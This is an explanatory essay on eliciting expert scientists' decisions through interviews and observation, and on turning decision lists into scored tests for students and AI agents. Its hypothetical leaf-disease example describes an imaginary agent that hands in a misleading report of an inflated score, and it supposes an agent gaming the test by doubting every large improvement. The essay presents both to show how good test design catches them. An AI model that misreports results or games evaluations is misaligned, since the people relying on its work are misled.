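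Verostek and colleagues criticize earlier studies of physicists, including the one by Price's group, for giving little insight into how and why the physicists made their decisions. Their own interviews with theorists covered assumptions in more detail. The theorists made assumptions when setting a project's direction, when connecting their model to the mathematics, and when revising a model that wasn't working. Verostek and colleagues also point out that a researcher may want to break an assumption to make a model more complex, an option that a scientist who only asks "Which simplifications are appropriate?" might not consider.

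### Is the list complete?

Price and colleagues say their framework describes the entire problem-solving process. Wieman writes that the 29 decisions seem sufficient to characterize it across all of science and engineering. The main support for this is the overlap between the interviews. If the list left out many important decisions, scientists in at least some of the ten fields should have reported decisions specific to their field.

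That argument is reasonable for decisions that most scientists make, but weaker for decisions that matter in only one field, because 31 structured interviews in ten fields come to about three per field. Airey adds that the volunteers had mostly trained in similar ways, at American universities within the last 15 to 50 years. Researchers trained elsewhere might, for example, choose problems differently or rely more on a senior colleague's judgment.

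The broad wording also makes overlap more likely. Anyone solving a research problem probably has to ask what information they need and how good their solution is. Wieman and Price think most of the list probably applies to the humanities too, since historians also have to decide whether their information is believable. If they are right, many of the entries describe careful inquiry in general, and it is less surprising that scientists in ten fields share them.

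The coders also worked from an existing list, and its entries were so broad that almost any decision would be close to one of them. A coder could have filed a new kind of decision under the nearest entry without noticing that it was new. Some entries also overlap. When the ecologist decided whether to analyze types of animals separately, she was also revisiting her earlier decision about how to narrow the problem. This overlap matters little in a description of how scientists work, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to score each decision separately.

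The group may have missed some decisions that involve other people. The experts often brought up teamwork, including how to navigate collaborations, and the group classified this as a skill rather than a decision. But a scientist who is stuck has to decide whom to ask for help, usually without knowing who has the answer, and that seems to fit the group's own definition of a decision.

### What an observer saw in the laboratory

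Dunbar's recordings of biologists at work suggest what the interviews may have missed. *How scientists think* describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He recorded their weekly meetings, where one member presents results and the others question them. Before a meeting, he asked the presenter what their hypotheses were, what they thought the data meant, and what they planned to do next. He therefore knew what the presenter thought before colleagues could change their mind.

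The recordings support parts of the list. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, which fits with how often experts told Price's group that they had looked for related problems (7). The biologists used 45 of the analogies to explain something, 23 to form hypotheses, 21 to design experiments and 10 to fix experiments that had gone wrong. All but two came from within biology. A biologist might look at a similar gene in clams, for example, to work out what a gene does in malaria.

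The theorists whom Verostek and colleagues interviewed looked for systems with similar mathematics, even if the systems had little else in common. Biologists and theorists both have to decide which related problems to use, but they look for them in different places, so an agent would need to learn where to look in each field as well as to "consider related problems."

Dunbar's group also studied what scientists do with unexpected results. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein, Green and colleagues (2004) analyzed 12 meetings from three laboratories. The scientists reported 417 results, 223 of which were inconsistent with their predictions. In the interviews by Price's group, 9 of the 31 experts didn't mention any decision about anomalies. Perhaps those nine projects went unusually smoothly, or the surprises were too small to count as significant. People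 telling the story of a success may also leave out surprises that led nowhere.

The biologists usually first blamed a problem with the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature. They did this for 196 of the 223 inconsistent results and considered a theoretical explanation for the other 27. They followed up 154 of the results with more experiments, and the unexpected result appeared again in 84 cases. They then offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of those 84.

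The scientists said they were cautious because experiments so often go wrong for technical reasons. The question "Are there significant anomalies?" leaves out this kind of knowledge. In a field with more reliable measurements, a scientist who blamed the method first could waste months.

In an experiment from the same paper, 32 students judged whether a pill made patients happy. At first, strong data influenced them less if they had been given a theory that made an effect implausible. By the time they had seen 40 patients, this difference was no longer statistically significant. So people without specialist training also discount surprising data at first and take it more seriously when it keeps appearing. A tester couldn't use this habit alone to tell an expert from a student.

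The laboratory results also show that a predictive model can be useful even when its predictions often fail. More than half of the results at these leading laboratories were inconsistent with the scientists' predictions, though often the experiment may have been at fault. The predictions still helped the scientists see which results needed an explanation.

Much of the reasoning in the meetings involved several people. In the laboratory that studied HIV, Dunbar found that 30% of the inferences combined premises from more than one person. In one talk there, a postdoctoral researcher drew 11 conclusions about how the virus works, and colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or discarded seven of them. Price's group heard about each project from one expert, who may have described a group's choice as one person's decision.

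Dunbar recorded a discovery as it happened. A researcher studying immune cells in hamsters expected one type to go to the heart and another to the joints, where each causes a disease, but both types turned up in both places. The head of the laboratory asked what the cells had in common, the researcher drew an analogy with a colleague's experiments, and the group began to look for an explanation. Until then, they had all assumed that a single mechanism brought the cells into an organ and started the disease there. They now proposed two separate mechanisms, which changed their predictive model.

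Dunbar asked the researcher one week later, and again after one, three and nine months, how the discovery had come about. The researcher never remembered the analogies from the meeting, or that the group had worked out the explanation together. A notebook probably wouldn't have helped, because Dunbar found that many key steps never get written down. The researcher could presumably still have told an interviewer that the results were unexpected and that the laboratory had changed its model. A coder could then have marked the right decisions on the list, even though the researcher had forgotten how the group made them.

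## How much of their expertise can experts put into words?

The immunology researcher in Dunbar's study remembered the discovery but not the reasoning that led to it. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how common this is. The answer matters for any test based on interviews, because scientists may remember what they decided much better than how they decided it.

### The argument over verbal reports

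In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, 52 passersby in a store judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

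Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice. In several of their studies, people who had only read about the situation predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. If scientists explain their decisions this way, an interviewer could learn as much from a colleague who had read the paper as from the scientist who wrote it.

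Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a problem-solving experiment from 1931, which is closer to research than choosing stockings is. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and made it a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some of them a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of these people said that it had helped and that the swinging cord hadn't. A biologist could just as sincerely credit an article for an idea that came from a remark at lunch.

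Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and don't claim to have shown that people could never report such processes accurately.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can report information they were paying attention to at the time. When asked about something they did not attend to, they have nothing to remember, so they infer an answer. This would explain the shoppers' mistake, since they were presumably paying attention to the fabric and not to where each pair lay.

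Answers also depend on how the interviewer asks. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" encourages people to put together a summary, and a question about motives may be about something they never had in mind.

Ericsson and Simon also suggest how to judge whether an answer comes from memory. Someone asked whether they used subgoals to solve a problem could say yes without remembering any. But if they describe particular subgoals that suit the problem and fit other evidence of how they solved it, they probably remember them. The biochemist who suspected clumps gave the second kind of answer, because she named a feature of the curve and her notebook would show that she added detergent the next day.

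The critical decision method meets these standards fairly well, since the interviewer asks about one real incident and what the expert noticed. But the interviewer also asks for reasons, and a scientist may be answering years after the decision.

More recent experiments suggest that people know more about how they make choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies, each described by nine attributes. The participants then said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reports and weights estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. Observers who saw the same choices and earned money for accuracy were worse at working out the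 weights, so the participants probably weren't just inferring them from their own behavior.

Participants' reports of how they had combined the attributes, for example by using a shortcut, matched the estimates less closely. The participants also had the attributes in front of them, whereas a scientist has to notice how steep a curve is before that can influence a decision.

### Remembering a choice and remembering the reason

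In *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, Price and colleagues say their study avoids the problem Nisbett and Wilson raised because it only identifies decisions. An expert can recall a choice between actions more accurately than the reasons for it, and researchers can compare the choice with what the expert did next.

One of their examples is a physician who had to rethink a diagnosis. He said the patient had seemed honest, "so we had to reevaluate", and then described searching the literature and ordering more tests. The coders recorded a decision about whether the information was believable. They didn't need to know whether the patient's apparent honesty had influenced the physician, because the fact that he ordered more tests showed that he had made a decision of that kind.

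This is a good defense of the list of decisions, but it works best for decisions that led to an action, such as ordering a test. A scientist who finds a result believable and carries on may do nothing that a researcher could check. The physician also reported the tests himself, so their match with his decision shows that his story is consistent, but he could have misremembered both.

The defense doesn't cover how experts made their decisions, which includes most of what a test writer would want from an interview, such as which cues mattered and what the expert expected to happen. It also covers the choice of a predictive model (decision 5) less well than the choice of an experiment. An experiment is an action, such as adding detergent, while the model is part of the rationale, such as the clumps the expert pictured when adding it.

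Two studies of researchers by David Feldon suggest that this distinction matters in practice. The earlier one, *Experimental design and analysis strategies* (2007), found that participants clearly described their general strategies, such as starting with a strong prediction from a theory, but left out at least 48% of the steps they had taken to design experiments and evaluate the results.

In the later study, *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010), psychology researchers with different levels of expertise designed simulated experiments and analyzed the data. Their explanations of what they had done were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more common where abstract processes, such as mental modeling, were more common. Using a predictive model is one such process, so interviews may be least accurate about what a test of predictive models needs to capture.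 However, the study used simulations in a single field, and a biochemist might explain a real project better.

### Where the figure of 70% comes from

People who promote cognitive task analysis often say that experts leave out about 70% of what they know, but they differ on what the 70% refers to. Yates, Feldon and Clark, describing a training course in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, say it is about 70% of the decisions experts make. Others say it is 70% of the information a novice needs. Experiments with surgeons have produced figures of about this size.

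In the first, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the large intestine with a flexible camera. The surgeons knew they should think out loud and describe every step and decision. Afterward, an analyst went through the recordings with them and asked probing questions. The researchers used the answers to write a checklist. While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 43%, 25% and 38% of its decision points, so on average they left out about 65%.

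A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), applied the same approach to cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three surgeons taught the operation, and three more helped produce the standard list.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Average share left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues | Decision points in a colonoscopy | 65% |
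| *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* | 5 decision steps in a cricothyrotomy | 73% |
| Same study | 14 items of clinical knowledge | 71% |
| Same study | 27 action steps | 51% |

The 73% comes from three surgeons and five decisions, so one more or one fewer omission would have changed it by almost seven percentage points.

The result also depends on which items are on the list. One item on the colonoscopy list is deciding whether you are having difficulty in the ascending colon, and a surgeon has little reason to mention that when the camera is moving easily. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that a more difficult procedure might have prompted the surgeons to say more. They also had no outside standard to compare their list with, so they relied on the surgeons' own interviews.

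Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the surgeons had "literally lost access" to the missing decisions. But the surgeons described many of them once someone asked the right questions, so they can't have lost access completely. Perhaps they hadn't thought to mention these decisions while operating. Or they may have worked out during the interview what they must have decided, as Nisbett and Wilson would suspect.

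The 70% figure describes teaching without an interviewer's help, so it is the wrong one to use when making a decision list. In the cricothyrotomy study, surgeons described 20 of the 46 items (44%) without prompting at the start of their interviews, and 31 (66%) with prompting. Even after a structured interview, the average surgeon left out a third of the list.

Interviewing more experts should reduce omissions. If each of three surgeons missed a third of the items independently of the others, all three would miss only about 4% of the items. Their omissions probably aren't independent, though, because surgeons with similar training will have stopped noticing many of the same steps. Researchers who build the standard list from interviews can't count the items that every expert left out.

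### Reliable interviews can still be wrong

A method is reliable if it gives much the same result when someone repeats it. For the critical decision method, a researcher could ask an expert to describe the same incident again months later, to check whether the expert's memory is stable. The researcher could also give one transcript to two analysts, to check whether the decision points depend on who reads it. Sullivan and colleagues had only one analyst, so they couldn't make the second check.

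But a reliable account may still be wrong. The immunology researcher left out the analogies every time Dunbar asked, and that consistency would have improved the interview's result on a reliability check.

To check whether an expert's account is valid, researchers need evidence from outside it, such as evidence that material based on the account is useful. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six surgeons separately and merged their accounts into a course on the cricothyrotomy. Twelve trainees who took this course averaged 17.75 out of 19 when they performed the operation on a model, compared with 15.14 for fourteen who took the usual course.

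The surgeons' advice evidently worked, but the researchers had based both the course and the scoring checklist on the same interviews. Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier studies of this kind changed both the source of the material and the design of the teaching, so trainees may have done better because the teaching was clearer. An instruction can also help trainees without describing what the surgeon was thinking.

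Contrived tasks offer a more direct check. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) describes these as tasks that reveal an expert's reasoning without necessarily asking about it. A researcher could show the biochemist two curves that differ only in steepness and see whether she orders the detergent test for both. If she does, steepness wasn't guiding her choice, even if she said in the interview that it was.

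### When to trust a judgment that an expert can't explain

A scientist may make good decisions without being able to explain them, or explain bad ones well. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied experts with good intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

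The environment has to be regular enough that the cues an expert can notice predict what will happen. The expert also needs the chance to learn these regularities through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Individual outcomes can still be uncertain in a regular environment. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds stay the same and the player sees thousands of results. Someone who forecasts world politics decades ahead meets neither condition, however long they have been doing it. Kahneman and Klein also warn that experts can feel confident even when neither condition holds.

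Spotting a faulty assay (a laboratory test that measures something in a sample) usually meets both conditions. Assays tend to fail in a limited number of ways, and a researcher who suspects a fault can often repeat the test within days. In the laboratories Dunbar studied, nearly half of the unexpected results that scientists followed up did not appear again. A biologist who has seen hundreds of such cases may correctly judge that a result is wrong without being able to say why.

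Choosing an analysis only partly meets the conditions. Statistical methods behave in regular ways, so ignoring that several measurements came from the same mouse will usually make a result look more certain than it is. But the software returns an answer either way, and researchers may never learn that it was misleading. The wrong choice may even reward them with a publishable result. Analysts can get much better feedback by practicing on simulated data, where they know the true answer.

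Choosing a research topic meets the conditions least well. Whether a topic turns out well depends partly on what other groups discover and which techniques appear, and it may take ten years to find out. A scientist may choose only a few dozen topics in a career, and seldom learns how the rejected ones would have gone. Some scientists may still choose well, by reasoning carefully or knowing about a technique that others have missed, but years of experience alone are weak evidence that a scientist chooses well.

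How well experts can explain a decision is a poor guide to how much to trust it. Scientists discuss their choice of topic at length in grant applications, so they can probably explain it fluently to an interviewer. The same scientists might say only that a faulty assay "looked off", even though there is more reason to trust that judgment than their choice of topic, because it comes from practice and feedback.

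### What can make the interviews better?

Interviewing several experts mainly fills in what each one forgot to mention. Price and colleagues had seen all 29 decisions by their fifth structured interview, although the average interview missed several. The choice of experts also affects the result. Klein and MacGregor point out that the most experienced people may be too busy for long interviews, and that less talkative experts may decline even if they are the best at the work. Experts may also be unwilling to contradict each other for professional reasons, so it is safer to interview them separately, as Campbell and colleagues did. These precautions don't reveal steps that all the experts have stopped noticing. Novices may be more useful for finding those steps, because they still have to think about them.

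Records can show what experts have forgotten and the order in which things happened. A lab notebook can show that the detergent test came before the literature search, even if the biochemist remembers it the other way round. A code history, which stores each saved version of a program, can show that a researcher tried and dropped three analyses before the published one. Records can also prompt memories, as in *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021), where researchers used video clips to help nine members of surgical teams recall their thinking. But a notebook seldom includes the reasons for a choice, and people who reread one may infer their reasons from it rather than remember them.

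An observer can catch what nobody would report, such as a colleague's question that changed the direction of a project. Observation therefore helps correct accounts that present a group's reasoning as one person's decision. The observer can't see what people think silently, so they still have to ask, preferably on the same day. Dunbar asked scientists before each meeting what they expected, which was better still because they didn't yet know how things would turn out.

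Price and colleagues studied only solved problems, so they couldn't tell whether the same decisions, made in the same way, also lead to failure. Interviews about failed projects would correct for this selection. Suppose the biochemist had once dismissed another compound because of a steep curve, and a competitor later turned it into a drug. Comparing the two cases would show how far to trust a steep curve, since she might overrate it if she remembered only her success. Experts can also explain failures too neatly, because warning signs are easy to find once a project has collapsed, so an interviewer would want to see what they wrote while they still expected the project to work.

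## How is a list of decisions turned into a scored test?

A test writer who starts from a list of decisions has to invent a problem that requires those decisions, then ask about them without giving away the answers. Wieman and Price think the most accurate test of expertise would set very broad tasks, such as designing a new cell phone, and compare people's solutions with experts' solutions. Few schools could afford to run or mark such a test. Questions about facts are cheap to mark, but answering them requires memory and hardly any decisions. In 2022, Price and colleagues published a template for tests that fall between these extremes.

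### A template for test problems

The group has used the template to make 30- to 60-minute tests in mechanical and chemical engineering, biochemistry, medical diagnosis and earth science. Each test opens with a realistic scenario that leaves out some necessary information and includes some that is irrelevant.

*Supporting Authentic Problem-Solving Through a Cornerstone Design Course in Chemical Engineering* (Burkholder, Hwang and Wieman, 2021) describes the chemical engineering test. The candidate supervises an intern whose design for a process to make a chemical contains three errors. One is that the process feeds leftover material back in but has no outlet (a purge), so impurities keep building up.

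Candidates receive the information in stages. They first see the flawed design and answer general questions about how they would judge it. Then they see a corrected version and answer more detailed questions. Next they get a list of facts and decide which ones matter, and finally they say whether a more efficient process would be better. In tests built on the template, candidates can't change an earlier answer after learning something new.

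Asking candidates to critique the intern's design keeps their answers comparable. If they designed a process from scratch, they might produce fifty different ones, and no marking scheme could cover them all. Finding flaws in another person's plan takes much of the same thinking as designing one, because both require imagining how a design would work. But the skills are not quite the same, and Burkholder and colleagues couldn't tell whether students who got better at finding the intern's errors would also find their own.

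Broad questions come before narrow ones. In a test about running in hot weather, the first question might be what matters for deciding when it is safe to run, and a later one might be whether sweating is important, and why. Some people won't think of sweating but can explain its importance once someone mentions it. If the narrow question came first, nobody could tell these people from those who would have thought of sweating unaided.

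When Burkholder and colleagues first gave their test, the question about safety came after a list of facts, some of which described toxic and corrosive chemicals. Students mentioned only the hazards on the list, so their answers didn't show what they knew about safety.

The template also includes what Wieman and Price call rescue points, which give candidates an important fact they may have missed. Later questions often build on earlier ones, so without these points a candidate who missed one fact could lose most of the marks. In a medical test, for instance, a candidate who forgot to order a blood test could lose the mark for ordering it but still receive the result and earn marks for interpreting it.

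Wieman and Price score answers on whether the candidate made the decision before a question prompted it, and on whether the reasoning and information behind it were correct.

### How a test can make the decisions for the candidate

The 2015 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, included questions in which students used a simulation to find out how hot weather affects a runner's body. In real life, someone who wanted to know when running becomes dangerous would have to make most of the 29 decisions. Wieman and Price found that the PISA questions focus on only two. Students have to plan how to collect data (decision 15), though only by changing one variable at a time, and draw a conclusion from the data (decision 21).

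The test writers had already made at least seven other decisions. In one question, they tell students to study the effect of air temperature and specify how many pieces of data to collect. Students therefore don't have to set a goal (3), work out which features matter (4), choose a predictive model (5) or narrow the problem down (6). They also don't have to divide the problem into parts (11), decide what information they need (13) or set priorities (14).

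PISA's official description of its science test doesn't show which decisions the questions require. Wieman and Price found 25 of the 29 decisions on their own list in PISA's published list of scientific competencies. A benchmark for AI agents could also describe skills that its questions don't require.

Wieman and Price suggest ways to let students make the decisions themselves. Test designers could simply ask in which conditions it is dangerous to run, and why. They could then ask which variables might matter, what information the student needs and which assumptions are reasonable. They could let students choose how to lay out their data, and add realistic scatter to the simulation's measurements so that students have to decide how far to trust them.

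The PISA writers had good reasons for their choices. Students had only a few minutes, the answers had to be practical to score, and it seemed fair to tell everyone exactly what to provide. The time limit matters much less for an AI agent, which can work on an open question for hours. But an agent's open answers are just as hard to score as a student's, and an agent can write far more of them.

### What decision tests have found about people

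In *Assessing problem-solving in science and engineering programs*, Burkholder, Price and colleagues (2019) tried out the chemical engineering test on students. The students' predictive models were less robust than experts', which limited how well the students could make predictions and explain what they observed.

In the 2021 study, 91 students took the test at the beginning and end of an introductory design course. The researchers based the marking scheme on the answers of three experts with decades of industry experience.

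| Average score | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the student's criteria for judging the design that experts also named | 15% | 25% |
| Share of the student's requests for information that experts also made | 39% | 59% |
| Share of the experts' three most important facts that the student ranked as essential | 51% | 59% |
| Share of the three design errors that the student noticed | 8% | 18% |
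| Share of four possible improvements that the student suggested | 12% | 27% |

There was no comparison group, so the course may not have caused all of the improvement. The separate scores also show what the students still couldn't do. The share who noticed the missing purge rose from 1% to 32%, but after the course 64% still said the intern's original design would work, about the same share as before.

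The first two scores measure what share of a student's answers the experts also gave, so every answer that isn't on the experts' list lowers the score. After the course, more students mentioned costs and energy use, which are sensible considerations, but the three experts hadn't named them as criteria. This scoring could cause trouble in a test for AI agents, because an agent that listed forty considerations would do badly. If the test instead counted how many of the experts' items an agent found, the same list would score very well. Limiting every agent to its five most important considerations would avoid both problems.

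Decision scores can also reveal weaknesses that don't show in the finished work. Burkholder and Wieman (2020), in *Process Design Versus Product Design*, gave the test to students in two final-year design courses, one on plant design and one on product design. In preliminary results, the plant design students drew better process diagrams, but the two groups were equally poor at identifying the important features of the problem and judging which information was relevant.

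*Exploring Expert Reasoning through an Optics Assessment* (Fritz and Wieman, 2019) describes how seven students thought aloud while solving three puzzles. In each puzzle, a spotlight shone on an ice cream cone, the light passed through a closed box, and an image appeared on a screen. The students had to work out which lenses were in the box and where they were. All seven drew a diagram of the light rays and identified the important features, so these skills didn't separate the stronger students from the weaker ones.

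The students who went straight to equations had more trouble later. Three others first worked out roughly how the strength of a lens and its distance from the cone would affect the size of the image. This simple predictive model also helped them check their answers. Only two students found suitable solutions to all three puzzles, and only those two showed every skill that Fritz and Wieman identified as separating the students.

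That match is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers identified those skills by watching the same seven students. *Assessing authentic problem-solving in heat transfer* (Zhang, Fatehiboroujeni and colleagues, 2022) has a similar problem. Zhang's team tested 12 expert engineers and 12 students, then developed the marking scheme that best separated the experts' thinking from the students'. A scheme chosen this way will separate those 24 people partly by luck, so researchers would have to use it on new people to find out how well it works. Likewise, a test tuned to separate strong AI models from weak ones would have to be tried on new models.

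### Not knowing, not thinking of it, and not managing it

People can miss a decision for different reasons. *Investigation of student and faculty problem solving* (Maries, Sayer and Singh, 2025) shows how a test can tell these reasons apart. The researchers asked physics students about the double-slit experiment, in which particles pass one at a time through two narrow slits and gradually form a pattern of stripes on a screen. The distance between the stripes depends on the particle's wavelength, which gets shorter as its mass or speed increases.

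One question was whether grains of sand could produce such a pattern in a well-designed experiment. Only one of 46 students tried to estimate a grain's wavelength. Yet nearly all of them correctly calculated a wavelength when told to in a straightforward question on the same quiz.

The researchers also interviewed five physics professors. One imagined a grain of sand moving at 100 meters per second and estimated its wavelength, then the angle between two stripes, and then how far away the screen would have to be for the stripes to be a grain's width apart. The answer was 10²² meters, or about a million light years. The professor had assumed a grain about a thousand times heavier than the researchers' estimate. With the lighter grain, the distance would still be about a thousand light years. The professor would have lost points if scored on the number, but the decision to make a rough estimate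 was good and the conclusion was right.

Even a more direct prompt may not be enough to get students to attempt a calculation. In the second part of the study, the researchers told new groups of students to use an explicit calculation to prove whether the sand experiment was possible, but only 8 of the 61 who answered attempted one.

A related question, about replacing electrons with protons, showed where the students got stuck. Maries and colleagues first checked whether the students knew the three equations they needed, then told them to use equations to explain their answer. Of 76 students, 40 knew all three equations. Only 17 of those 40 tried to use all three, and 8 used them correctly. A single score for the final answer would have grouped together students who didn't know the equations, those who knew them but didn't use them, and those who made a mistake in the algebra.

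### What logged actions reveal

Testers could watch what people do instead of prompting them. Wieman and Price describe two computer simulations they have used for this. In one, students attach meters and other components to a hidden circuit to work out what it contains. In the other, they find the weight of a package by balancing it on a beam.

The recorded keystrokes revealed only a limited set of decisions. They did show some students switching from a poor strategy to a better one. Students who paused after receiving new information did better than those who immediately tried something else, presumably because they were thinking about it. *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* reports a similar difference between experts, who examined the context of a task carefully, and novices, most of whom skimmed it. But when students thought aloud while using the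 simulations, researchers heard many decisions that the keystrokes didn't show. For now, Wieman and Price prefer written questions.

*A systematic review of empirical studies using log data* (Wang, Cock and colleagues, 2023) covers 70 papers that used such data to study scientific inquiry and problem solving. The tasks and the methods for turning actions into measures of skill varied greatly, which makes it hard to generalize from the results.

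An AI agent's trajectory usually includes the notes and explanations it wrote as it worked, along with its actions. But some choices don't appear in any of these. If an agent never mentions that a result might be wrong, a reader can't tell whether it considered the possibility and dismissed it or never considered it.

### Three formats for testing AI agents

In the simplest format, the tester describes a project at the point of a decision and asks the agent what it would do next. For the biochemist's suspicious compound, the agent might get a page of background and the measurements from Tuesday. Such questions take few resources, so a tester can ask thousands of them, and every agent faces the same situation. But the description can easily reveal something an expert would have had to notice. Writing that "the curve was unusually steep", for example, points the agent to the important cue.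 It is better to supply the measurements and let the agent notice how steep the curve is.

A tester can also restart a real project in the middle. The agent gets the files and notes as they stood on a particular day, and the tools to continue the work. It has to discover for itself that the curve is a problem. This works best for projects done entirely on a computer, where the agent can run any analysis it chooses. In a laboratory project, the agent may order an experiment the original team never ran, and someone then has to run it or invent a plausible result.

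The starting day can also be a clue. If every restart begins just before something goes wrong, an agent that has learned this pattern will look for trouble even if it has noticed nothing. Testers can prevent this by including some uneventful days. They should also avoid projects whose published results might be in the agent's training data.

The third format is to give the agent only a goal, let it work from start to finish, and have people or another AI model code the decisions in its trajectory. The coding resembles what Price's group did with interviews, and the coders need to know the field just as well. This format reveals the least to the agent, but the results are hard to compare because different agents run into different decisions. A careful agent may also avoid a problem early and never have to recognize it, so a scoring scheme that looks only for recognition would give it no credit.

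| Format | Cost | Realism | What the test gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question at a frozen decision point | Low: one answer per item | Low: the tester selects what the agent sees | That there is a decision, which one it is, and sometimes the options |
| Restart in the middle of a project | Medium to high: the tester has to reconstruct the project and run the agent | High for computer-based work | All the earlier choices, and perhaps that something important is about to happen |
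| Coding of a free trajectory | High: long runs and expert coders | Highest | Only the goal |

A direct question reveals that there is a decision to make, and it often suggests the answer too, since a tester who asks "Is this result believable?" probably has a reason to doubt it. Noticing the need for a decision may matter more for an agent that will work unsupervised than choosing well once someone has pointed it out. Testers can measure the difference by presenting the same decision twice, first as part of a restarted project and then as a direct question.

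### A worked example

Suppose a team is training an AI model to tell from photographs whether a plant has a certain disease. They have 2,000 photographs of 400 plants, half of them diseased. Each plant appears in four photographs of the upper side of a leaf and one of the underside. The disease shows only on the upper side. The team trains the model on most of the photographs and keeps 400 to test it.

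Last week, the model classified 71% of the test photographs correctly. Then a team member rewrote the script that prepares the data, and the score rose to 89%. The new script evens out the lighting, which might help a little, but it also wrongly assigns each photograph to training or testing at random. The old script kept all five photographs of a plant in the same set. Now more than 99% of the test photographs have at least one other photograph of the same plant in the training set, so the model can recognize the plant and remember whether it was diseased, without learning what the disease looks like.

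The tester gives an agent the project folder and asks it to continue the work and write a short report for the team. The folder contains both scripts, the scores, a breakdown of the scores by type of photograph, and some irrelevant messages about a new graphics card. The score rose from 76% to 89% on upper sides and from 52%, about what guessing would give, to 88% on undersides. Better lighting can't explain the rise on undersides, because there is nothing there to see.

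After the agent hands in its report, the tester asks a question about each decision the agent missed. A correct decision earns one point if the agent made it unprompted and half a point if the agent made it only after being asked. The table shows the items and the scores of two imaginary agents, D and E.

| Decision | Question for agents that missed it | What earns credit | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
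| Is the result believable? (18) | How far do you trust the 89%, and why? | Doubting it because photographs of the same plant are in both sets | 1 | 0.5 |
| Is there an anomaly? (20) | Does anything in the breakdown of scores not fit? | Pointing out the rise on undersides | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What information is needed next? (13) | You can train the model once more. What would you change? | Keeping the new lighting but putting each plant's photographs back together | 1 | 0.5 |
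| What conclusion is appropriate? (21) | A colleague kept each plant's photographs together and got 74%. What should the team report? | Saying that most of the gain came from the mistake and the rest could be chance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 3.5 | 2 |

Agent D reads the new script, notices the random assignment, and retrains the model with each plant's photographs kept together. The score falls to 74%. D reports that most of the improvement has disappeared and that, with only 400 test photographs, the remaining three points could be due to chance. It never opens the breakdown by type of photograph, but spots the strange result on undersides when the tester asks about it.

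Agent E reports that the new script raises accuracy to 89% and recommends using it from now on. This report would have misled the team, but E answers all four of the tester's questions correctly. It even explains why training the model again with a different random assignment would be useless: the score would be near 89% again. E would have got full marks on a test made up only of these questions.

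The last question in the table is also a rescue point. An agent that couldn't think of the right training run is still told the run's result, and can then show whether it would draw the right conclusion. So the tester has to ask about the next step before revealing the 74%.

A different agent could also score 2 by making two decisions unprompted and missing the other two even when asked. That agent lacks some of the knowledge, while E has the knowledge but doesn't use it unless asked. The total doesn't show this difference, so the tester should report prompted and unprompted decisions separately.

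Half a point for a prompted decision is only a convention, and the right value depends on how people will use the agent. A team that leaves the agent to work overnight and acts on its report should perhaps give no credit for prompted decisions, because nobody will be there to prompt it. A scientist who discusses every result with the agent might give prompted decisions nearly full credit.

Asking one question can also make later ones easier. For example, asking E how much it trusts the 89% gives it a reason to look for a mistake. This is hard to avoid with people, but the tester can save an AI agent's state when it hands in the report, start four copies from that point, and ask each copy a different question.

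An agent might also do well on this test by doubting every large improvement. To check for this, the tester needs a second version of the folder in which the improvement is real. In this version, the new script keeps each plant's photographs together and fixes an old error that had cropped the diseased spots out of many pictures. The overall score again rises from 71% to 89%, but this time the score on upper sides rises from 76% to 98% and the score on undersides stays at 52%. An agent that still blames the mixing of photographs hasn't looked at the evidence, and probably earned its points on the first version just by doubting any large improvement.

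## Who says which decision was right?

In the leaf-disease example, the tester knew the right answers because they had planted the mistake. A question based on a real project, such as one about the biochemist's decision to add detergent, has no planted mistake, so its writer needs another answer key, or standard for scoring the choice.

### Four answer keys

| Answer key | What counts as right | What it rewards | How it fails |
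|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | The answer that the experts agree on | Following good practice in the field | The experts may all make the same mistake |
| The spread of a panel's votes | Each answer, in proportion to its votes | Judging as experts typically do | Cautious answers can earn marks without much knowledge |
| What the original researchers did | Adding detergent, because she did | Retracing a path that led to a result | Other paths may have been as good or better |
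| What happened when someone tried the options | The option that worked best | Choosing what works | A poor choice can succeed by luck |

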